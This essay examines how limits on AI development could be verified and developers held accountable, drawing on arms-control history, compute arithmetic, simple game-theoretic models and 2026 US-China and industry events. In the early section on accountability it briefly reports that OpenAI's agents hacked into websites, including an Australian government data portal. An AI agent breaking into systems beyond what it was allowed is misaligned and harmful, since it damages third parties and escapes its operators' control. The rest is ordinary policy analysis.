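# Verifying Limits on AI and Holding Its Developers to Account Before the Technology Becomes Strategically Valuable

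## What verification and accountability mean for AI

States and companies accept limits on a technology less readily once it gives them an advantage over their rivals. If that is right, anyone who wants limits on artificial intelligence (AI) should develop ways to verify them, and to hold developers accountable for harm, before the advantage grows. Another reason to start early is that the technical work is slow. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the verification methods they surveyed need years of research before anyone could use them. AI already gives the United States and China an advantage, so starting early can now only mean starting before that advantage grows further and both governments' positions harden.

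### Checking a rule and answering for conduct

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. The idea comes from arms control. *Verification in All Its Aspects* (United Nations, 2007), a report by a panel of government experts, gives it three aims: detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence among the parties. The panel stressed that a check has to catch a violation early enough for the other parties to bring the violator back into line, or to counter the threat, before the violator benefits from it.

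Accountability, as Bovens (2007) describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must inform the forum about what it did and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow every time. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. For a similar reason, he does not treat transparency as a synonym for accountability. A company can publish a long safety document that nobody in particular has a duty to examine.

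Suppose a company submits a declaration, its own statement of the chips, sites or activities that a rule covers, saying that one of its data centres holds 40,000 AI chips. Verification happens when an inspector counts the chips and reports whether that number is correct. Nobody has been harmed, and the inspector needs no power to punish. Now suppose the same company builds an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computers. The company is held to account when the law requires it to report the accident, a regulator asks why the safeguards failed, and a court makes it pay the victim. Such an accident is plausible because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

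Verification and accountability are each weak without the other. The UN panel held that verification deters only if violators can expect clear and assured consequences. A regulator that hears about accidents only from the company can judge only what the company chooses to tell it. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

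Verification and accountability also require different relations of power. A government can fine a company, but no higher authority governs the United States or China. The UN panel left the final judgement on compliance to the states themselves, even where an international body does the inspecting. Two rival powers could therefore have excellent verification and hardly any accountability in Bovens's sense.

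### What makes a technology strategically valuable

A technology is strategically valuable when it gives a state or company so large an advantage over rivals that the holder would feel giving it up as a serious loss. That is a looser notion than the one in the academic literature, where Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

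*Importance* is the asset's economic or military usefulness. *Externality* covers the benefits and risks that individual firms or armed services ignore because they fall on others. *Nationalization* is the degree to which those effects help one nation against another. The three factors are multiplied, so an asset that scores near zero on any one of them scores near zero overall. Basic medical research is important and has large externalities, but its strategic level is limited because the benefits spread to rivals as well as allies.

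Ding and Dafoe note that the formula may give nuclear weapons a low score for externality, because states already attend to everything that matters about them. This score makes sense because the formula is meant to identify assets that need a government's attention because firms and military branches would otherwise neglect them. It does not measure how reluctant a state would be to give up an asset, and nuclear weapons would rank near the top on that measure.

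On either reading, value comes in degrees and changes with circumstances. Ding and Dafoe treat nitrate as strategic from 1914 to 1918, when the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean supply it needed for explosives. They date the strategic value of railways to 1850–1890 and that of integrated circuits to 1980 onward. Nitrate's chemistry was the same before and after the war, but countries' ability to cut off each other's supply changed. AI will therefore not become strategically valuable on a particular day, and the argument for acting early has to be that limits and accountability become harder to establish, perhaps unevenly, as dependence and rivalry grow.

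For a state, the advantage is economic and military strength relative to other states. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. These restrictions suggest that the US government would not readily give up its lead.

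For a company, the advantage is over competitors, and it often consists of knowledge, such as a training method or a model that nobody else can match yet. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that companies guard information because competitors might learn the insights behind their edge, while states fear that others will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A company and a state can therefore value the same advantage differently. One American developer's lead over another may be worth a lot to its shareholders but very little to the US government, since the capability stays in the country either way.

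### How developers train and run a large model, and why chips matter

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with instructions for combining them. Developers start with random values. Software feeds the model stretches of text, and the model predicts the next fragment of a word, called a token. The software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving skill. This long computation is called the training run. Developers usually follow it with post-training, in which they reward good answers and completed tasks. Then they fix the parameters and run the model, which answers users' questions one token at a time. This stage is called inference.

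Both stages consume compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. People measure compute by counting chips or arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Writers often confuse FLOP, which measures an amount of work, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP per parameter per token, two for making the guess and four for working out the correction:

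training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that achieves 40% of that in practice would need about 9,500 years. Forty thousand such chips would need 87 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 56 megawatts, enough to supply more than 40,000 American homes.

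Running a model takes far less computation per use than training it. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a 500-token reply from a model with a trillion parameters takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is a few seconds of work for one chip. Serving millions of people still fills large data centres, but the work splits into small jobs that separate groups of chips can do independently. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has so far required a single very large job on machines that constantly exchange results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore reserves the term "large-scale" for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and proposes to leave everything smaller alone. That threshold will change as training grows. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the compute used for frontier training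 doubled about every six months over the past decade, which amounts to roughly a millionfold increase.

The chips are specialised to do vast numbers of multiplications in parallel and pass the results quickly to neighbouring chips, on a far larger scale than an ordinary laptop processor can. Very few firms can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, as bottlenecks. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

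AI systems also need data and algorithms, but nearly every proposal for verification begins with chips, mostly because they are physical objects. A supplier can withhold them, and a building full of them needs a large supply of electricity. Inspectors can also count them, so a state that promised to keep no more than 40,000 chips at a site could at least let inspectors in to check. An algorithm may fit in a few pages, a dataset can be sent across a border over a cable, and copying either one leaves the original in place. A state that promised to give up a training method could therefore never show that it had deleted the last copy.

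An inspector can learn from a chip count how much computing a site could do, but not what the site is doing, since the same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart also describe two trends that weaken the link between big buildings and powerful models. Better algorithms produce more capability per FLOP, and distributed training lets several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, work together on one large run. Anyone relying on chip counts would therefore have to lower the threshold over time and look at ever smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings, because only a few factories make the chips and a monitor can follow them from there.

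### Three kinds of rule

What an inspector would need to find out depends on the rule.

Limits on development restrict what anyone may build. A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP or, in one of Harack's examples, forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A FLOP limit suits verification best because it concerns a physical quantity. Training the trillion-parameter model above takes about 83 million chip-hours, so a data centre that can account for all but five million of its chip-hours did not train that model by itself. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to check directly because someone must first decide which measurable property identifies it, and compute is an imperfect stand-in.

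Limits on use restrict what people do with systems that they may lawfully own. Harack's example is a state showing that its civilian computing resources are not doing military work. Another is the understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi of November 2026, which in Bessent's words means that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Counting chips is almost no help in verifying such limits, because the permitted and the forbidden use can involve the same model on the same machines. The difference may be who gave an order and whether anyone read the recommendation before acting on it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, but think states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a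 serious effort.

Duties to test and report allow developers to build models under certain conditions. Baker and colleagues describe a rule under which developers must test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. The checker then has to establish that the tests took place, that the developer released the same model it tested, and that the tests measure what they claim to measure. Cryptography and secure hardware can help confirm that the models are the same, but they cannot make a bad test valid, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing AI models as still in its early stages. Under any of these rules, a developer may comply fully with a technical requirement that does little to reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues treat choosing effective requirements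 as a separate problem from verifying them.

Verification and accountability overlap most often in duties to test and report, because a national regulator can demand a company's report, question it, and fine the company for falsifying it. No such regulator exists to enforce a limit on development that binds rival states.

### The position in late 2026

Some jurisdictions, including the European Union, China and some American states, have rules for companies, but there is no international limit on AI development in force to verify. The Trump–Xi understanding concerns how AI is used, not how it is developed, and the summit's written statements don't mention it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)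 reported that a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in the days before they met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

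## Why states resist limits on a technology that gives them an advantage

Chan's doubts about an AI treaty fit the historical record. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) observes that states have mostly competed in military technology without agreed limits. It adds that agreements need some trust, and that the rivals who most need an agreement usually trust each other least. But governments have several reasons to refuse limits, and better verification would address only some of them.

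### Four reasons to refuse

The most familiar reason is fear that a rival will cheat. A state that keeps its promise while its rival secretly builds the forbidden weapon ends up worse off than if neither had promised anything. The fear grows when the weapon could be decisive and when a state could build it quickly, because the honest side then has little time to respond.

States also care about relative gains, meaning how much an agreement benefits them compared with their rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had 500,000 advanced chips and China had 150,000, and that a treaty allowed each 100,000. Both might be safer from accidents, but the United States would give up 400,000 chips and its whole lead, while China would give up only 50,000 chips. A treaty that halved both stocks would keep the United States ahead, and China would have to agree to stay behind.

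Either bargain is harder to reach when a government hopes for a lasting lead. A government that expects to pull further ahead sees a limit as giving up future gains, while one that expects to catch up sees it as a freeze imposed while it is still behind. Both governments can be optimistic at once. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, described roughly this situation at a panel discussion that VOA reported. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

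Finally, governments fear that inspectors will spy. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn how its owner cools them, connects them and protects them from attack.

Verification directly addresses only the fear of cheating. It can't make an unequal bargain equal or change an optimistic government's belief that its lead will last, and it makes the worry about spying worse.

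### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the danger of exposure as the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that gives them the same balance of power without the expense. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why they don't make one, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked.

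One explanation is that an inspector who can see whether a military base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack the base. In a workable deal, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement). The tension between these requirements is called the transparency-security trade-off.

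Coe and Vaynman formalise this as a bargaining game between a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. The rival can respond to arming with war or an arms build-up of its own. When the rival relies only on its own intelligence, without inspectors, a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the cheat gets *W*, the value of being newly armed, instead of *V*, what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, and the rival can offer part or all of it as a reward for good behaviour. The cheat loses that reward if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become visible, or if the attempt fails but the rival detects it, which happens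 with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts future benefits.

Letting inspectors in makes cheating less attractive. But it also means the deal must be worth enough to cover what each side could get by walking away, including what the inspecting state could gain by using what it learned against its host.

Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying. A more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring, but in their model that prevents agreement only when the extra monitoring reveals too much beyond compliance.

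The model treats arming purely as an expense, but a state that limits AI may also give up medicines, software and economic growth. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this omission in a note about motor vehicles. The great powers of the 1920s could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss could have made that deal unacceptable even with perfect monitoring.

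The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Inspections must be more intrusive if the technology is small, can be produced quickly at many sites, and looks like a civilian product. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for that reason. The trade-off also depends on which other secrets are kept near the thing being inspected, and on how secretive the state already is. Counting chips in a large commercial data centre should therefore be fairly safe for the owner. Checking what the chips are computing is riskier, because the same machines may hold the parameters of a company's best model and the methods that produced it.

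### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their account on three settings. Iraq is the most striking because it obstructed inspectors despite having so little left to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. The programmes were still suspended when the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them.

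Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its staff. But it also protected Saddam while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors to an AI data centre could likewise be mistaken for proof of a secret training run.

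Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain refused them because it was hiding its own weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government could similarly want to keep inspectors out of its AI facilities because they might find that it was further behind than its rivals or allies assumed.

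The Cold War cases discussed in a later section follow the same pattern. States agreed to limits where satellites could check compliance or where negotiators had narrowed inspections enough to protect other secrets.

The evidence is substantial but not conclusive. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety, not at random, and they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said about it. Officials may cite secrecy to hide other objections. Coe and Vaynman note, for example, that the Soviet leadership eventually concluded its generals were resisting inspections mainly to conceal bureaucratic waste and incompetence.

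### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. It is much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model.

A state under inspection gains *G* if it cheats and loses 10 if the inspectors catch it. The inspectors' access, *t*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (everywhere, at all times), and their chance of catching a cheat equals *t*. Cheating brings no net gain as long as the expected loss, 10*t*, is at least *G*. Access also exposes secrets, which harms the inspected state by 5*t*. The deal is worth 3 to that state, so it will accept inspectors only if 5*t* is no more than 3, or *t* is no more than 0.6.

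| Gain from cheating | Cost of exposed secrets | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the state accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5*t* | 0.2 | 0.6 | Any access from 0.2 to 0.6 works |
| 8 | 5*t* | 0.8 | 0.6 | No deal |
| 8 | 3*t* | 0.8 | 1.0 | Any access from 0.8 to 1.0 works |

One would expect *G* to rise, here from 2 to 8, as a technology becomes more strategically valuable. Once *G* passes 6, a deal is no longer possible. With these numbers, research into inspection methods that reveal less can make a deal possible again even after the stakes have risen, by reducing the harm from exposure from 5*t* to 3*t*.

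Rising stakes can also affect the other quantities. If the technology has become more dangerous, mutual restraint may be worth more, and at *G* = 8 a deal worth 4 instead of 3 would be just enough without any new methods. With the deal still worth 3, raising the penalty *L* from 10 to about 13.3 would also be enough. But the secrets inside the building may be more valuable too, which would push the cost of exposure above 5*t*. Greater strategic value makes agreement harder only if the temptation to cheat and the cost of exposure grow faster than the benefits of restraint.

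### Which weapons resist regulation

Scharre and Lamberth summarise work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied this question through the history of particular weapons. Watts identifies six criteria that affect how readily a weapon can be regulated: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Effective weapons tend to be harder to regulate, as do those that armed forces already use widely or whose wounds field hospitals can treat. Public revulsion makes control easier. Powerful states often try to restrain weapons that would upset the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed, and the record for new weapons is mixed.

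Crootof considers only outright bans and lists eight factors that affect their chances. A ban is more likely if a weapon causes needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It is less likely if the weapon has proved militarily useful, and less likely still if nothing else can do the same job. A narrow, clearly worded ban works better than a vague one, and an existing treaty can help unless the weapon later becomes more useful. Campaigners and public opinion have some influence. Success also depends on how many states join and which ones.

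Scharre and Lamberth condense these lists into two questions. The first is whether a limit is desirable, meaning whether states want to restrain their enemies' use of the weapon more than they want to keep it themselves. States weigh its military value against its horribleness, which includes the risk of provoking an arms race or a crisis. The second is whether a limit is feasible, which depends on whether states can draw a clear line, comply with it in practice and check that others do, and on how many of them have to agree. All three accounts give great weight to military value, but Scharre and Lamberth reject the idea that states only ever ban useless weapons.

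AI does badly on most of these criteria. It is useful, armed forces are adopting it, and it doesn't cause a distinctive injury that would disgust the public, as poison gas did. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is infeasible, but that states could restrict specific uses. AI does better on the number of countries involved, at least for limits on the largest training runs, because few countries have the chips for such runs.

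### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a difficult case for any theory that states won't accept limits on valuable weapons. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power. The treaty capped the size of each ship, the calibre of its guns and the total tonnage of each fleet. Britain and the United States could each have five tons for every three of Japan's, and France and Italy could have less than Japan.

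By two of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, effectiveness and deployment, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 should have failed, because navies prized capital ships and had built their plans around them. The other criteria better explain why it succeeded. The governments wanted to avoid a ruinously expensive building race, the limits were easy-to-understand numbers, and only five states had to agree.

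Compliance was also easy to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that the treaty did not provide for inspections and didn't need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper readers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small breaches of the tonnage limits but was confident it would notice large ones. Governments therefore didn't have to expose their other secrets by admitting inspectors.

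The terms also made the bargain easier for the leading powers to accept. No state gave up all its battleships, and the ratio preserved the American and British advantage over Japan. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when everyone has many. The same reasoning applies to limits on fleets.

The treaty and its successor, signed in London in 1930, held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while states kept arming in other ways. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political change in Japan and Germany. Detection still worked, but Japan's government no longer wanted the limits, and better verification wouldn't have changed its mind.

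The episode also complicates the case for acting early. States limited battleships when they were a mature technology at the height of their prestige. Military aviation was much younger and still unproven, but the same powers failed to limit air forces because they couldn't distinguish the civilian aircraft industry from the military one. In this comparison, how easily outsiders could check compliance mattered more than how early negotiations began.

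### Would rational rivals prefer restraint?

So far, the rivals have wanted the advantage that the technology offers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is different, because the reasons to want to win it are also reasons to fear it. If winning would let one state dominate the others, a rival about to lose might start a war to prevent it. A state that hurries to finish first might also lose control of what it builds.

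They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to winning and races only because it expects the other to race. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise of restraint is worthless without enforcement.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2 and being left behind at 0. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds. Verification could lead a government to choose restraint by giving it grounds for a higher estimate.

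Now suppose the government values racing alone at 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. The government would race even if it were certain that its rival would comply, so verification would not change its decision without some penalty for racing.

Katzke and Futerman may be right about the dangers, but their conclusion predicts how governments will behave only if those governments also believe that winning would be worse than mutual restraint. A leading state has good reason to think otherwise, because it expects to win and may also believe that a comfortable lead would give it time to make its system safe. President Trump's remarks in Shenzhen in November suggest this view. He called the technology "almost completely good" while conceding that it had some bad elements, VOA reported, and he said that the United States opposed "any form of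 globalist regulation".

Sceptics also object that rivals use arms control to gain an advantage. On this view, a state that is behind proposes limits to slow the leader down, then drops them once it has caught up. Some of the historical support for this suspicion comes from American conduct. Coe and Vaynman cite John Maurer's finding that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. They also cite James Cameron's argument that beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to negotiate at all.

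Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to have it at the lowest cost, so self-interest alone needn't prevent a deal. This is persuasive when a treaty can write the leader's advantage into its terms, as the Washington ratio did, but less so for AI, because nobody knows how much a one-year lead will be worth or which inputs a treaty would have to limit to preserve it. A leader that can't tell what its advantage is worth will find it hard to accept anything in exchange.

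### What governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Khaleej Times, 2026). At the White House, Xi said he wanted AI's development to stay "always under human control". The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

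Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for passing those reports on. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Even an emergency warning involves a small transparency-security trade-off, because a government that reports an accident may reveal what its systems can do and where its defences failed.

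Bessent told an American audience in the second week of November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they reached their unwritten understanding on human involvement in major military operations there. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called more generally for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, neither government can point to a definition of a "major military operation" or say whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds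 counts as involved.

Those definitions would determine whether the understanding constrains either country's armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A strict rule would slow those decisions, while a loose one would let both armed forces carry on as before.

Bessent saw no contradiction between the understanding and the chip restrictions his government had tightened that same week. He said human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. He also said China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, both governments were protecting their positions, with the United States guarding its lead and China reducing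 its dependence on the United States.

This conduct fits the claim that states refuse limits on what gives them an advantage, but it is a weak test of that claim. The published accounts of the two summits mention no proposal for a verified limit, so neither leader had to accept or reject one. Trump's dislike of international regulation and immature verification methods would also help explain the result.

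Governments with less of a lead in AI to protect asked for more oversight. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

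According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, which is non-binding and specifies no thresholds. If an advantage makes states resist limits, we would expect the two leading powers, the United States and China, not to sign. But a country can easily endorse limits that would mainly bind others, so the signatures are weak evidence of how the governments that signed would behave if they had the lead.

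On 9 November, France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands also backed. The US and Chinese governments again stayed out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Ten AI companies did sign, including the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised to permit some independent testing of their models. Opinion within the United States was divided, and later that month the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

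## Why companies resist limits, and when they ask for them

The Paris Call was one sign that AI companies may accept limits. Another was that, throughout 2026, firms spending heavily to get ahead also asked governments to slow the whole industry down. Whether a company resists a limit depends on which of its interests the limit threatens and whether its competitors must obey it too.

### What a company stands to lose

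A frontier developer pays for chips long before it earns anything from the model trained on them, so a delay postpones income that its investors expect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale on record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Quartz reported that he had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in an earlier essay.

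Companies also worry about losing ground to rivals. A delay may do a company little harm if its customers have no better alternative, but a great deal if one competitor carries on. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

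Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI treated even its record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as commercially sensitive, though it decided to publish the record. Outsiders who watched a training run would learn far more. In the OpenAI policy statement *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) prefers that the federal government require independent assessments, partly because it could set consistent rules for assessors' security and access to sensitive information.

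Legal liability can lead a company to resist limits or to ask for them. A developer that tests for a danger and records the results creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use, which gives it a reason not to test. But a developer might welcome regulation if complying with it gave protection from lawsuits. Amodei rejected such protection in his essay of 30 November, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argued that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they had complied with AI legislation.

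Compliance costs matter most when rules conflict. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of rules from the 1,000 or so bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety.

A limit that binds every competitor removes a company's fear of falling behind rivals, but the company may still oppose it because it delays revenue, exposes secrets or creates new liabilities. In June 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a transparency law might become necessary because more powerful models could weaken companies' incentive to disclose, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. His argument applies the general claim about strategic value to AI companies.

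### When a company's interest becomes the state's

A national champion is a company whose success the government treats as the country's own. A rule that slows such a company may also slow the country, which gives the government a reason to exempt the company from limits.

OpenAI has appealed to this reasoning. In its letter to Newsom, it asked him to imagine winning the Space Race with California's aerospace and technology firms hampered by state rules. Two months later, in comments to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the Trump administration's view that the national lead in AI depends on chips, data, talent and energy, all of which OpenAI also needs to grow. The argument may be correct, but it leaves a government judging the safety of a product it is relying on for its national lead.

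Government contracts create a more direct tie, and a government can penalise a contractor for restraint. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the military's pressure. If a rival accepts such terms, the company that refused loses the customer and the government still gets what it wanted.

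### A limit for one and a limit for all

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. The invented numbers below combine each company's profit with its share of the harm if an accident happens. A's result comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, though both would have got 3 if they had both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

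A law that makes both companies slow down gives each of them 3, so a company can refuse to slow down alone and support the same limit for everyone without contradicting itself. But the law has to be enforceable, because A gains 2 by breaking it while B complies. As with arms inspections, the expected penalty must at least match that gain, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be at least 4.

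A company's support for the common limit depends on what it would earn with and without it. If a third company not covered by the law keeps racing and takes customers from both A and B, slowing down together might be worth only 0.5 to each, less than the 1 each gets from racing. If A is so far ahead that it would earn 4 when both race, A loses from a common limit even though B gains.

Companies may be unable to escape the dilemma by agreeing among themselves. Antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. A developer that wants a common limit may therefore have to ask the government for one.

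### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company giving up a promise it had made on its own. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) added that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

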